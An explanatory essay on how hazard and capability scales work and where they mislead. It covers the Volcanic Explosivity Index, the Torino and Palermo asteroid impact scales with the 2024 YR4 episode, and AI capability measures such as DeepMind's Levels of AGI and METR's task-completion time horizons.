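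| 5 | from 1 km³ | over 25 km | 14 years | Mount St. Helens, 1980 |
| 6 | from 10 km³ | over 25 km | 72 years | Pinatubo, 1991 |
| 7 | from 100 km³ | over 25 km | 2,800 years | Tambora, 1815 |
| 8 | from 1,000 km³ | over 25 km | 78,000 years | Yellowstone, 631,000 years ago |

Volcanologists also weigh the height of the ash column, the duration, and descriptions from "gentle" to "colossal". These criteria can conflict. Poland (2022), a geophysicist at USGS, gives the example of Parícutin, the volcano that emerged in a Mexican cornfield in 1943. It threw out 1.3 cubic kilometers of tephra, enough for a 5, but it did so over nine years and never exploded violently, so volcanologists rate it 4. If they had only the deposit to go on, they might well have chosen 5. The 2022 eruption of Hunga Tonga-Hunga Haʻapai had the opposite problem, an extraordinarily high column for its volume of ash. Volcanologists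 gave it a provisional 5, though some later estimates of the volume would make it a 6.

Many old eruptions have no measured volume or column height. If the record shows only that an eruption was explosive, volcanologists give it a default rating of 2. That probably helps explain why level 2 eruptions are slightly more frequent than level 1 eruptions in the table, although smaller eruptions should be more common. Another likely reason is that many of the smallest eruptions went unreported. When an old account implies something larger, such as a summit collapse, the Smithsonian Institution's catalog treats the eruption as a 4 or more. *Global database on large magnitude explosive volcanic eruptions (LaMEVE)* (Crosweller, Arora and colleagues, 2012) keeps such eruptions but labels their sizes "assumed" and gives them the lowest grade for data quality, so that users can leave them out.

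The VEI works well for its original purpose, studying how often eruptions of different sizes occur. The number of reported eruptions has climbed for centuries, but according to the Global Volcanism Program's *Has volcanic activity been increasing?*, the number rated 4 or higher has stayed about constant for more than a century. Those eruptions are hard to miss, so the rise in reports of smaller ones must come mostly from better reporting, not more volcanic activity. Reports even fell during the two world wars, when people were preoccupied.

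### Mount St. Helens and El Chichón

According to USGS's archived glossary entry on the *VEI*, volcanologists developed the index partly to help estimate how eruptions affect climate. But Newhall and Self warned against using it alone for this. In *Volcanic Eruptions and Climate*, Robock (2000) quotes them as saying that they used "no atmospheric data" and that climate researchers should add a factor for magma composition. Many studies still used the VEI unmodified.

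A climate researcher cannot infer from an eruption's score how much material reached the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, even though that is one of the index's criteria. The index lists such an injection as "possible" at level 3, "definite" at level 4 and "significant" at level 5 and above, but Newhall and Self ranked their 11 criteria by reliability and put this one last. A volcanologist can rate an eruption 5 from its ash deposit, without any evidence about the stratosphere.

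Ash has little effect on climate because most of it falls out of the air within minutes to a few weeks, though small amounts can stay in the stratosphere for months. The cooling comes mainly from sulfur dioxide, which turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere over several weeks. These droplets scatter some sunlight back into space, and the haze takes about a year to fall to roughly a third of its peak. The amount of sulfur depends on the chemistry of the magma and the gas that collects above it, so two eruptions with similar amounts of ash can release very different amounts of sulfur.

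Mount St. Helens in Washington State and El Chichón in Mexico erupted less than two years apart, and both rate a 5 on the index. St. Helens put so little sulfur into the stratosphere that its effect on global climate was negligible. El Chichón released 7 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, and its cloud circled the globe in three weeks. Instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii recorded a clear drop in direct sunlight, and Robock photographed a red volcanic sunset in Wisconsin a year later.

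Schmidt and Black's *Reckoning with the rocky relationship between eruption size and climate response* describes the 1783–1784 eruption of Laki in Iceland, which consisted mostly of lava fountains. It rates only a 4 on the index, below St. Helens, but released about 100 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide.

| Eruption | VEI | Sulfur dioxide (million tonnes) | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
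| Laki, 1783–84 | 4 | about 100 | Northern Hemisphere up to about 1°C cooler |
| Mount St. Helens, 1980 | 5 | about 1 | Negligible worldwide |
| El Chichón, 1982 | 5 | 7 | Cooling, partly hidden by El Niño |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | 6 | 20 | World about 0.4–0.5°C cooler |

All the ratings in the table are correct by the rules of the index. St. Helens threw out about a cubic kilometer of tephra, and Laki was less explosive. The error comes from using the ratings to answer a question about climate, and measuring the ash more carefully would not fix it. A hospital manager who planned staffing from an AI model's exam score would make the same kind of mistake, however accurately the exam was marked.

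*The impact of hemispherically asymmetrical volcanic aerosol injections*, a recent study of how eruptions affect winter weather around the North Atlantic, still selects eruptions rated 5 or higher on the index. That threshold includes St. Helens, though the study also considers the eruptions' sulfur emissions.

### Measuring the sulfur or the cooling

Climate researchers have tried several alternatives. The British climatologist Hubert Lamb had built a "dust veil index" by 1970, using reports of eruptions and red sunsets, measurements of sunlight and estimates of the volume of material. For some eruptions he also used the drop in temperature that followed. Critics called this circular, because anyone using the index to show that eruptions cool the climate would be partly comparing temperatures with themselves. Robock removed the temperature information, ran a climate model again and got much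 the same result, so the circularity did little harm in this case. Circularity is still a good reason to keep the effect out of a measure of the cause, because otherwise nobody can test how closely the two are related.

Newer indices focus on sulfur. Some use satellite measurements of the gas, and others use the acid and sulfate preserved in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica. Ice cores can record eruptions that nobody witnessed. On one such index, St. Helens scores 0.00 and El Chichón 0.06, against 0.50 for Tambora in 1815. But ice-core indices overestimate eruptions near the poles, and the records become sparse further back in time.

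Even a perfect measure of sulfur would not predict the cooling exactly. Pinatubo and El Chichón are two degrees of latitude apart, but after one trip around the globe their clouds were 15 degrees apart because the winds differed. The cooling also does not grow in proportion to the sulfur, partly because larger emissions tend to form larger droplets, which scatter less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner.

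Schmidt and Black therefore propose grading the effect separately. Their Volcano-Climate Index runs from 0 to 6+ and deliberately excludes measures of the eruption. Its main criterion is the largest monthly drop in global temperature compared with the five years before the eruption. Researchers could compare the grades with VEI or sulfur emissions to find out how often a given amount of cooling occurs, and after what kind of eruption.

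A grade for effects also has drawbacks. Researchers usually have to wait 6 to 24 months for the temperature record, although they can use climate models to give a provisional grade earlier. They also have to separate the eruption's effect from everything else affecting temperatures at the time. A strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, developed around the time of the El Chichón eruption and overwhelmed its cooling in parts of the tropics. A global average hides regional differences, so Schmidt and Black recommend assessing regional effects separately.

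### Nevado del Ruiz and Eyjafjallajökull

The VEI is also a poor guide to deaths. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, erupted on the night of November 13, 1985. The eruption rates a 3, a size that occurs four or five times a year worldwide. Hot ash and rock melted part of the ice cap, and the water ran down the river valleys, where it picked up soil and boulders and became a series of mudflows. About two and a half hours later, the mudflows buried Armero, a town more than 70 kilometers away. About 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

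Pinatubo, in the Philippines, threw out at least a hundred times as much material in 1991 as Nevado del Ruiz, in Colombia, had in 1985, but killed fewer than a thousand people after officials moved tens of thousands out of its reach. In Colombia, scientists had published a map a month before the eruption that showed Armero in the path of mudflows, but nobody evacuated the town. To foresee the disaster, an observer would have needed to know about the ice, the valleys, the town and the lack of an evacuation, as well as the size of the eruption.

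Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland rates a 4, mainly because of its volume of ash, as its column reached only about 9 or 10 kilometers. Meltwater from the glacier above the vent helped break the magma into very fine ash, and the wind carried it over some of the busiest airspace in the world. Under the rules at the time, pilots had to avoid volcanic ash altogether. In April 2010, airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in roughly a week, and their trade association estimated the losses at around $1.7 billion. British regulators then allowed aircraft to fly through ash below a set concentration, and most flights resumed while the volcano was still erupting.

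That loss came partly from the ash and partly from the rule. European aviation was exposed and unusually vulnerable, and regulators could reduce the vulnerability with an announcement. La Soufrière's 2021 eruption in the Caribbean also rated a 4 but had no comparable effect on air travel.

The attention an eruption receives is another poor guide to its size. The Global Volcanism Program notes that the 1956 eruption of Bezymianny, in a thinly populated part of Russia, was remarkably similar to that of St. Helens, but the world's press hardly noticed it. A scale based on news reports would rate the two eruptions very differently, even though volcanologists consider them almost the same.

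### Magnitude and intensity in volcanology

The VEI also combines two properties of the source that do not always go together: how much an eruption throws out and how fast. The volcanologist David Pyle proposed measuring them separately. Crosweller and colleagues give his formulas:

Magnitude = log₁₀(erupted mass in kilograms) − 7

Intensity = log₁₀(eruption rate in kilograms per second) + 3

St. Helens and Parícutin show why it helps to score magnitude and intensity separately. St. Helens erupted about 1 cubic kilometer of tephra, or 10¹² kilograms at 1,000 kilograms per cubic meter, the density that Crosweller and colleagues assume when nobody has measured it. Magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the mass in kilograms, minus 7, so St. Helens scores 5.0. The eruption lasted about nine hours, so it averaged about 31 million kilograms per second. Intensity is the base-10 logarithm of that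 rate, plus 3, which gives 10.5.

By the same method, Parícutin's 1.3 cubic kilometers gives a magnitude of 5.1, slightly above St. Helens. But Parícutin erupted over nine years, at an average of about 4,600 kilograms per second, so its intensity is only 6.7. St. Helens erupted nearly 7,000 times as fast. On the VEI, St. Helens is a 5 and Parícutin a 4, so a reader who sees only the ratings would probably assume that Parícutin was the smaller eruption.

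The figures are rough, but errors in mass change the magnitude little because the scale is logarithmic. If the true mass of St. Helens's tephra were half the estimate, its magnitude would fall by only 0.3. The new measure also usually agrees with the old one. In the database that Crosweller and colleagues assembled, magnitude matches VEI for more than 80 percent of eruptions at every level from 4 to 8.

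Volcanologists and seismologists use "intensity" differently. Pyle's intensity is the rate of eruption, which describes the cause, whereas an earthquake's intensity describes its effects, which vary from town to town.

The effects of the St. Helens eruption varied from place to place. In Yakima, 135 kilometers to the east, the ash cloud made the day so dark that the streetlights came on, and the temperature stayed at 15°C for 15 hours. The cloud never passed over Boise, Idaho, where the day was normal. On a scale of intensity like the one seismologists use, Yakima would get a high grade and Boise the lowest. The volcanologists' figure of 10.5 describes the whole eruption, so it is the same for both cities.

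### Very small explosions

The VEI also fails at the bottom of the scale. In 2008 a new vent at Kīlauea in Hawaii produced a series of small explosions. At least seven left measurable deposits, of about 9 to 300 cubic meters. They all rate a 0, a level that Newhall and Self described as "gentle" and "effusive", although they were entirely explosive and threw blocks of rock at a visitor overlook. The national park closed a large area for years, and officials twice evacuated more than 2,000 people.

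Discover's *Revamping the Volcanic Explosivity Index (Or Tiny Eruptions Need Love, Too)* describes a 2013 proposal by Bruce Houghton and colleagues to extend the scale below zero, with each step down marking a tenfold drop in volume. The 2008 explosions would then rate between −2 and −4, and volcanologists could use the index to tell small explosions apart. Levels 2 and above would stay as they are.

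This makes the VEI a better measure of size, but still a poor measure of danger. Discover also describes a 2013 explosion at Mayon in the Philippines that probably rated a 0 but killed five climbers. A negative number would describe the size of that explosion more accurately, but would make it look even less dangerous to anyone who didn't know people were near the crater.

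## How did the asteroid scales rate an event that has not happened?

Seismologists and volcanologists rate events that have already happened, but astronomers who find an asteroid on a path close to the Earth have to rate a collision that might happen decades later and probably never will. Their ratings therefore depend on how likely the collision is as well as how large it would be. They use one such scale for the public and another among themselves. The public scale alarmed people so often in its first five years that astronomers rewrote it.

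### The Torino Scale

In March 1998, astronomers said they could not rule out that asteroid 1997 XF11 would hit the Earth in 2028. The New York Post's headline was "Kiss your asteroid goodbye". Astronomers then found older sightings of the asteroid, recalculated its orbit and announced that it would miss by a wide margin. They also made and quickly withdrew a prediction about another asteroid, 1999 AN10, an episode the European Space Agency (ESA) described as a further embarrassment.

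Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had been working on a rating system for such cases since the early 1990s. Colleagues turned down a version in 1995, but a workshop in Turin (Torino) adopted a later one in June 1999. The International Astronomical Union endorsed it the next month and named it after the city. According to MIT News' *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters*, Binzel hoped people would react to an asteroid rated 1 as Californians react to a magnitude 1 earthquake, with a "So what?"

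The table summarizes the levels as NASA now describes them.

| Level | Color | Chance of collision | What the collision could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Effectively zero, or the object is very small | Rarely any damage |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely | – |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely | – |
| 3 | Yellow | 1% or more | Localized destruction |
| 4 | Yellow | 1% or more | Regional devastation |
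| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat | Regional devastation |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat | Global catastrophe |
| 7 | Orange | Very close encounter, still uncertain | Global catastrophe |
| 8 | Red | Certain | Localized destruction |
| 9 | Red | Certain | Regional devastation |
| 10 | Red | Certain | Global catastrophe |

Binzel defined the levels of the Torino scale on a chart. One axis is the probability of a collision, and the other is the energy it would release, which depends on the asteroid's mass and speed. Lines divide the chart into numbered regions, and an asteroid's level is the number of the region it is in. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel concedes that no single number can perfectly capture a problem with several dimensions. He also recommends always giving the date of the encounter with the rating, because the date does not affect the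 level.

An asteroid's estimated size hardly changes as astronomers learn more, so its rating changes mainly with the probability of impact and can skip levels. In Live Science's *Just the tip of the iceberg*, Binzel explains that a small asteroid at level 3 can never become a 4. If astronomers found that it was certain to hit, it would jump straight to 8. A higher rating also doesn't always mean greater danger. A large chance of a global catastrophe is a 7, while the certain destruction of a small area is an 8, though most people would probably prefer the second.

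The scale rates the energy of the cause and leaves out where the object would fall. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which briefly seemed like it might hit the Earth in 2032, could have landed anywhere along a path from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. If an impact had been certain, it would have rated an 8 whether the asteroid hit the middle of the Atlantic or a large city. NASA estimates the effects separately by simulating many possible impacts, modeling the blast, heat and tsunami from each, and counting the people within reach.

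Leaving out exposure matters most for small objects. Any impact below 1 megaton (the energy of a million tons of TNT) rates a 0, even if it is certain to happen. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 was about 20 meters wide and released about half a megaton of energy, so it would have rated a 0 even if astronomers had seen it coming. It damaged more than 7,200 buildings and injured over 1,500 people.

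### The Palermo Scale

Specialists wanted a finer measure to decide which asteroids to observe first. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, objected that the Torino Scale gives similar collisions the same score whether they are 90 days or 90 years away. They also objected to its whole-number scores, because two nearly identical cases can fall on either side of a boundary. This happened with the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. The three centers that calculate impact risks, at NASA, at ESA and in Italy, agreed on its impact probability to within 20 percent, but the two European centers rated it 1 and NASA rated it 0.

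Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo Scale, which compares a predicted impact with the background risk, meaning the chance that some other object at least as energetic hits the Earth first:

Palermo value = log₁₀ [P_I / (f_B × ΔT)]

P_I is the probability of the impact, ΔT is the number of years until it would happen, and f_B is the number of impacts per year, on average, with at least the same energy. They estimate that frequency from the energy E, in megatons:

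f_B = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

The scale is logarithmic, and each step up is a tenfold increase in the ratio of the asteroid's risk to the background risk. A value of 0 means the two risks are equal, −2 means the asteroid's risk is 1 percent of the background risk, and +2 means it is 100 times as large.

For 2024 YR4, the calculation begins with the energy. The asteroid was about 55 meters wide. At the standard density Chesley and colleagues assume, 2.6 grams per cubic centimeter, a sphere of that size weighs about 226 million kilograms. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, gives the asteroid's impact speed as 17 kilometers per second. Half the mass times the speed squared is about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ joules, or roughly 8 megatons.

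The second formula gives 0.03 × 8^(−0.8), or about 0.0057 impacts of at least that energy per year, which is one about every 175 years. On February 18, 2025, when the probability peaked, the possible impact was 7.84 years away. The background risk over that time was 0.0057 × 7.84, or about 4.5 percent. ESA put the probability of impact at 2.8 percent, about 0.63 times the background risk. The base-10 logarithm of 0.63 is −0.20, the peak value listed in ESA's *Newsletter March 2025* (2025). NASA's estimate of 3.1 percent gives about −0.16.

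So even at its peak, 2024 YR4 was less likely to hit the Earth by December 2032 than some unknown asteroid of its size or larger. ESA concluded that the case was "not so unusual". That conclusion depends on the background rate, which is uncertain. Live Science, citing a NASA chart, describes such a strike as roughly a once-in-a-thousand-year event. With that rate, the same calculation gives about +0.55, which would put the asteroid at more than three times the background risk.

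Chesley and colleagues also multiply probability by energy to get an "expected energy", which leaves out the date of impact and the background risk. For 2024 YR4 this was 2.8 percent of 8 megatons, or about 0.22 megatons. A 0.22-megaton impact that was certain to happen would have the same expected energy, but people beneath it would need to stay away from their windows, whereas astronomers could respond to 2024 YR4 by observing it for longer. Multiplying probability by consequence helps to rank many cases, but anyone deciding what to do about one of them needs both numbers.

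Their most extreme example is Eros, a very large asteroid with about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth roughly a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, but its Palermo value is −3.9, because many other large objects are likely to hit the Earth before then.

The two scales often give different ratings. In *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, Mulligan and Chapman suggest that adding 2.5 to the Palermo value and rounding would usually give about the same number as the Torino Scale. The table shows the results of their rule for the five asteroids with the highest Palermo values in ESA's list.

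| Asteroid | Year of possible impact | Highest Palermo value | Torino level | Palermo value + 2.5, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apophis | 2029 | +1.07 | 4 | 4 |
| 2002 NT7 | 2019 | +0.18 | 1 | 3 |
| 1950 DA | 2880 | +0.17 | none (over 100 years away) | 3 |
| 2024 YR4 | 2032 | −0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| 2004 VD17 | 2102 | −0.23 | 2 | 2 |

The rule works for Apophis and 2004 VD17 but is off by two levels for 2002 NT7. That asteroid ranks above 2024 YR4 on the Palermo Scale but well below it on the Torino Scale, where level 3 requires at least a 1 percent chance of collision.

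### The alarms and the new wording

Astronomers created the Palermo Scale for one another, but they posted its values on public websites. In July 2002 reporters noticed that the asteroid 2002 NT7 had a positive value. Prominent British and American news media presented it as the first positive value, although ESA's list dates one for 1950 DA to that April. On the Torino Scale, 2002 NT7 was near the boundary between 0 and 1. CNN switched to the Torino rating within hours, and astronomers ruled out the impact within days. Mulligan and Chapman describe the coverage as confusing throughout.

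A Torino Scale rating set off another alarm a year later. Asteroid 2003 QQ47 was rated 1, and its chance of collision peaked at 1 in 250,000, according to NASA's *Asteroid 2003 QQ47's Potential Earth Impact in 2014 Ruled Out*. Time's *Apocalypse No* quoted headlines such as "Earth is Doomed" and "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014", and counted five earlier overhyped warnings since 1997.

Binzel blamed the official description of level 1, "events meriting careful monitoring". Astronomers took this to mean that somebody should keep tracking the asteroid. Binzel said in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl 2005) that the public thought scientists were worried and were watching to see whether everyone was going to die. Donald Yeomans, who managed NASA's asteroid program, was also concerned about credibility. He said in *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler 2005) that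 people saw NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw the prediction the next.

The International Astronomical Union's working group decided to publish what astronomers knew after a few days of checking, although some astronomers preferred to say nothing until they were sure. Publishing early made a clear explanation more important. Binzel and colleagues published new wording in a book chapter late in 2004, after nearly a year of consultation, and publicized it in April 2005. The table compares the lower levels, with the original headings from Infoplease's *A Richter Scale for Close Encounter Asteroids* and short descriptions from the Los Angeles Times' *The Odds of Getting Hit by an Asteroid*.

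| Level | 1999 wording | Revised wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Events having no practical consequences" | "No hazard" |
| 1 | "Events meriting careful monitoring" | "A routine discovery"; no cause for public attention or concern |
| 2 | "Events meriting concern"; a marginally close encounter | "Meriting attention by astronomers"; no cause for public attention or concern |
| 3 | "Events meriting concern"; small chance of local destruction | "Meriting attention by astronomers"; public attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away |
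| 4 | "Events meriting concern"; small chance of regional devastation | As for level 3, with regional devastation |

For levels 1 to 4, the authors also added that new observations will probably move the asteroid to level 0. They didn't change the calculations, so every asteroid kept its level.

### Apophis and 2024 YR4

Just after the new wording appeared in print, astronomers rated an asteroid 4, the highest level any has reached. The asteroid, then called 2004 MN4 and later named Apophis, is about 335 meters wide. In December 2004, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on April 13, 2029 rose to 2.7 percent. By the following April, further tracking had lowered its rating to 1, and it later fell to 0. Astronomers are now confident that the asteroid will pass safely in 2029, close enough for billions of people to see.

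Brian Marsden, an astronomer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, complained to Adler that the ratings for Apophis had jumped around from day to day. He proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left before its first possible impact, and ignoring any object with a ratio below 0.01. Under this rule, astronomers would have ignored 2024 YR4 until about January 23, 2025, only days before it reached level 3.

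A telescope in Chile discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach. The table shows its rating from discovery to withdrawal, using figures from Borzych, Live Science, and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025).

| Date | Chance of impact in 2032 (NASA) | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | about 0.05% | 0, then 1 |
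| January 21, 2025 | 0.55% | 1 |
| January 28 | 1.2% | 3 |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 3 |
| February 19 | 1.5% | 3 |
| February 20 | 0.28% | 1 |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0 |

According to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025), 2024 YR4 was the first asteroid to rate a 3 on the Torino scale. Once its chance of impact reached 1 percent, astronomers also had to notify governments. On January 29, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA coordinates, sent the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise. The network withdrew the warning on February 24 (IAWN, 2025).

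The probability rose and then fell because of how astronomers narrow down an orbit. After a few weeks of observations, they can only place an asteroid's position eight years ahead somewhere along a long, thin strip. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that strip that the Earth covers. Suppose the strip is 1,000,000 kilometers long and every position on it is equally likely. The Earth is about 13,000 kilometers across, so the probability is 1.3 percent. New observations shorten the strip to 420,000 kilometers. If the Earth is still inside it, the probability rises to 3.1 percent, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When the strip shrinks again and the Earth falls outside it, the probability drops to nearly zero.

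ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* reports that the share of possible orbits that hit the Earth grew until February 18. The next day, observations with the Very Large Telescope in Chile cut the probability in half. The change did not surprise specialists. On January 22, Paul Chodas of NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies had said the probability could reach 4 or 5 percent, and that he hoped it would then drop to zero.

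A long rise is less typical than the famous cases suggest. If astronomers' probabilities are sound, an asteroid now at 1 percent has only about a one-in-three chance of ever reaching 3 percent, because its possible later probabilities must average 1 percent. Most probabilities fall soon after discovery, as Borzych also notes, and few people hear about those asteroids. The news mostly covers asteroids whose probabilities kept rising, so the public mainly sees a rise followed by a withdrawal.

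### What the rewording achieved

Binzel considers 2024 YR4 a success for the new wording. He told Live Science that the outcome had been "pre-baked" into the description of level 3, which says that new observations will most likely move the asteroid to level 0. Borzych also judged the episode mostly a public relations success. He found that most news reports described the small chance of impact accurately and without sensationalism.

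Binzel invented the scale and NASA's planetary defense office commissioned the review, so neither source is neutral. Press reports are only indirect evidence of how worried readers were. Many outlets called the asteroid a "city-killer", and journalists kept asking why the probability changed, even though the new wording was supposed to explain this. One newspaper redrew an amateur's map of the possible impact points and wrongly included several more countries, and smaller papers copied the error.

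The weeks that 2024 YR4 spent at level 1 may be better evidence of whether the rewording worked, because the rewording aimed to stop alarm at the low levels. Level 3 calls for public attention when the possible impact is less than a decade away, as it was for 2024 YR4. In Borzych's account, the flood of press inquiries began only after the asteroid reached level 3, whereas in 2003 a level 1 rating for 2003 QQ47 was enough for headlines about Armageddon. This is only one comparison, and 2003 QQ47 was more than a kilometer wide, which made its possible impact a more frightening story.

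Two new observatories, NASA's NEO Surveyor and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, should soon find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as astronomers can find now. Binzel told Lea (2025), in *'That's impact probability zero folks!'*, that low ratings will therefore be common but "not particularly newsworthy". The rewording will have worked if newspapers treat them that way.

### Designing a scale for forecasts

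Separate scales for experts and the public can each do one job well. Chesley and colleagues thought the Torino Scale's simplicity made it poor for research but good for the public. Its broad levels also hid an unimportant disagreement over 2024 YR4. At the peak, the three centers put the probability of impact at 3.1, 2.8 and 2.3 percent, all of which rated level 3. But 2002 NT7 showed that experts can't keep their own scale to themselves once its values are online. They therefore have to agree on which number to quote and explain why the other one looks different before reporters ask.

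The wording should also state who needs to act. Binzel drew this lesson partly from the color-coded terrorism alerts that the United States introduced after the attacks of 2001, which critics faulted for not telling people what to do. In the revised Torino Scale, levels 1 to 4 are mainly for astronomers, and government planning is first mentioned at level 5. But the label also has to reach the right people, and with the asteroid 2024 YR4 it often didn't. Astronomers who track orbits noticed its level 1 rating, but many who use radar or measure an asteroid's physical properties don't follow the risk lists. The Goldstone radar in California could have observed the asteroid only until about December 29, before NASA had confirmed the rating. NASA's infrared telescope in Hawaii had until January 2, and its astronomers heard too late. When another asteroid, 2025 FA22, reached level 1 in April 2025,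 the warning network tested an automatic alert.

People also need to know in advance that a rating will probably change, and officials need rules for when it does. The warning network must issue a notice when the probability of an impact rises above 1 percent and another if it falls back below. Space agencies can also wait when waiting will bring better information. Their guidelines let them start planning a mission when an object wider than 50 meters has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years, but in February 2025 they chose to wait until the asteroid faded from view that spring. Waiting did little harm because telescopes were improving the estimate of the orbit every week and the possible impact had a fixed date. Forecasters of AI's impact usually lack both advantages.

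## What do scales of AI capability measure?

Researchers who want to rate AI before its effects appear usually measure capability, which they can test as soon as a model exists. Astronomers can rate an asteroid years before it might arrive by measuring its path and estimating its mass, but AI researchers have not agreed on a quantity to measure. Some rank a system against people, others express its ability in hours of human work, and others combine the results of dozens of tests into a number without a unit. AI companies also set danger thresholds, which depend partly on the harm a system could do.

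### Ranking AI against people

In 2023, Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task, separately from general ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarizes the framework, but the table follows the original.

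| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | – | Calculator software | – |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
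| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

The levels are defined by percentiles of skilled adults, so they are ordinal. A system that moves from level 2 to level 3 outperforms another four in ten skilled adults, but the improvement required may be small or large, depending on how much people differ at the task. The scale also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A chess program that beats every human is at level 5, and so is a newer program that always beats the first one.

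*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, replaces the single level with a profile of ten faculties of general intelligence, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and people the same tasks under the same conditions, and keep the tasks private so that no system could have seen the answers in training. For each faculty, they would report the share of people the system outperforms.

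The comparison group has also changed, from adults who have the skill being tested in the 2023 levels to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school in the framework Burnell and colleagues propose. A system that translates Finnish as well as an average professional translator is at the 50th percentile of the first group and close to the top of the second. "99th percentile" is therefore a much weaker claim in the newer framework. Burnell and colleagues warn that even a system with that score on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny. Much of the framework is still a plan, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition are scarce.

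Other researchers keep a single level but make it harder to reach. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions for five levels. At level 2, a system must keep improving itself for at least seven days in a row in at least one domain. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) scores each family of abilities by the system's worst result and grants a level only if every family passes, so strong coding cannot make up for a weak memory. But a very capable system then gets a low level for one serious weakness, even if that weakness doesn't affect its work. AlphaFold, for example, needs no social skills to predict the structures of proteins. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the energy they use. The AI scale named after him has no such quantity, so its thresholds are judgment calls.

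### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to find a more natural unit of capability than scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI. Systems were reaching top scores ever faster, and scores on different benchmarks could not be compared directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed tracking the length of the tasks that a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need.

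METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its researchers estimate a horizon. They pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can, then take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length:

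ln[p / (1 − p)] = k × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, k is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. For a system with a horizon of four hours and a k of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 77 percent of one-hour tasks and 23 percent of 16-hour tasks. It crosses 80 percent at 48 minutes, which is the system's 80 percent time horizon. The same system can therefore have a horizon of four hours or of less than one hour, depending on how reliable it has to be.

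Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for four hours. It also does not mean that the agent has a 50% chance of success on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

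The horizon has grown fast. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a doubling time of seven months since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that by November OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month rate.

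METR has had trouble measuring the top of its scale because long tasks are expensive to build and slow for people to complete. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Choices in the analysis also matter more for models near the top of the scale. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but changed older ones less.

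*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite has much longer tasks, so METR can measure longer horizons, but most of the human completion times are estimates.

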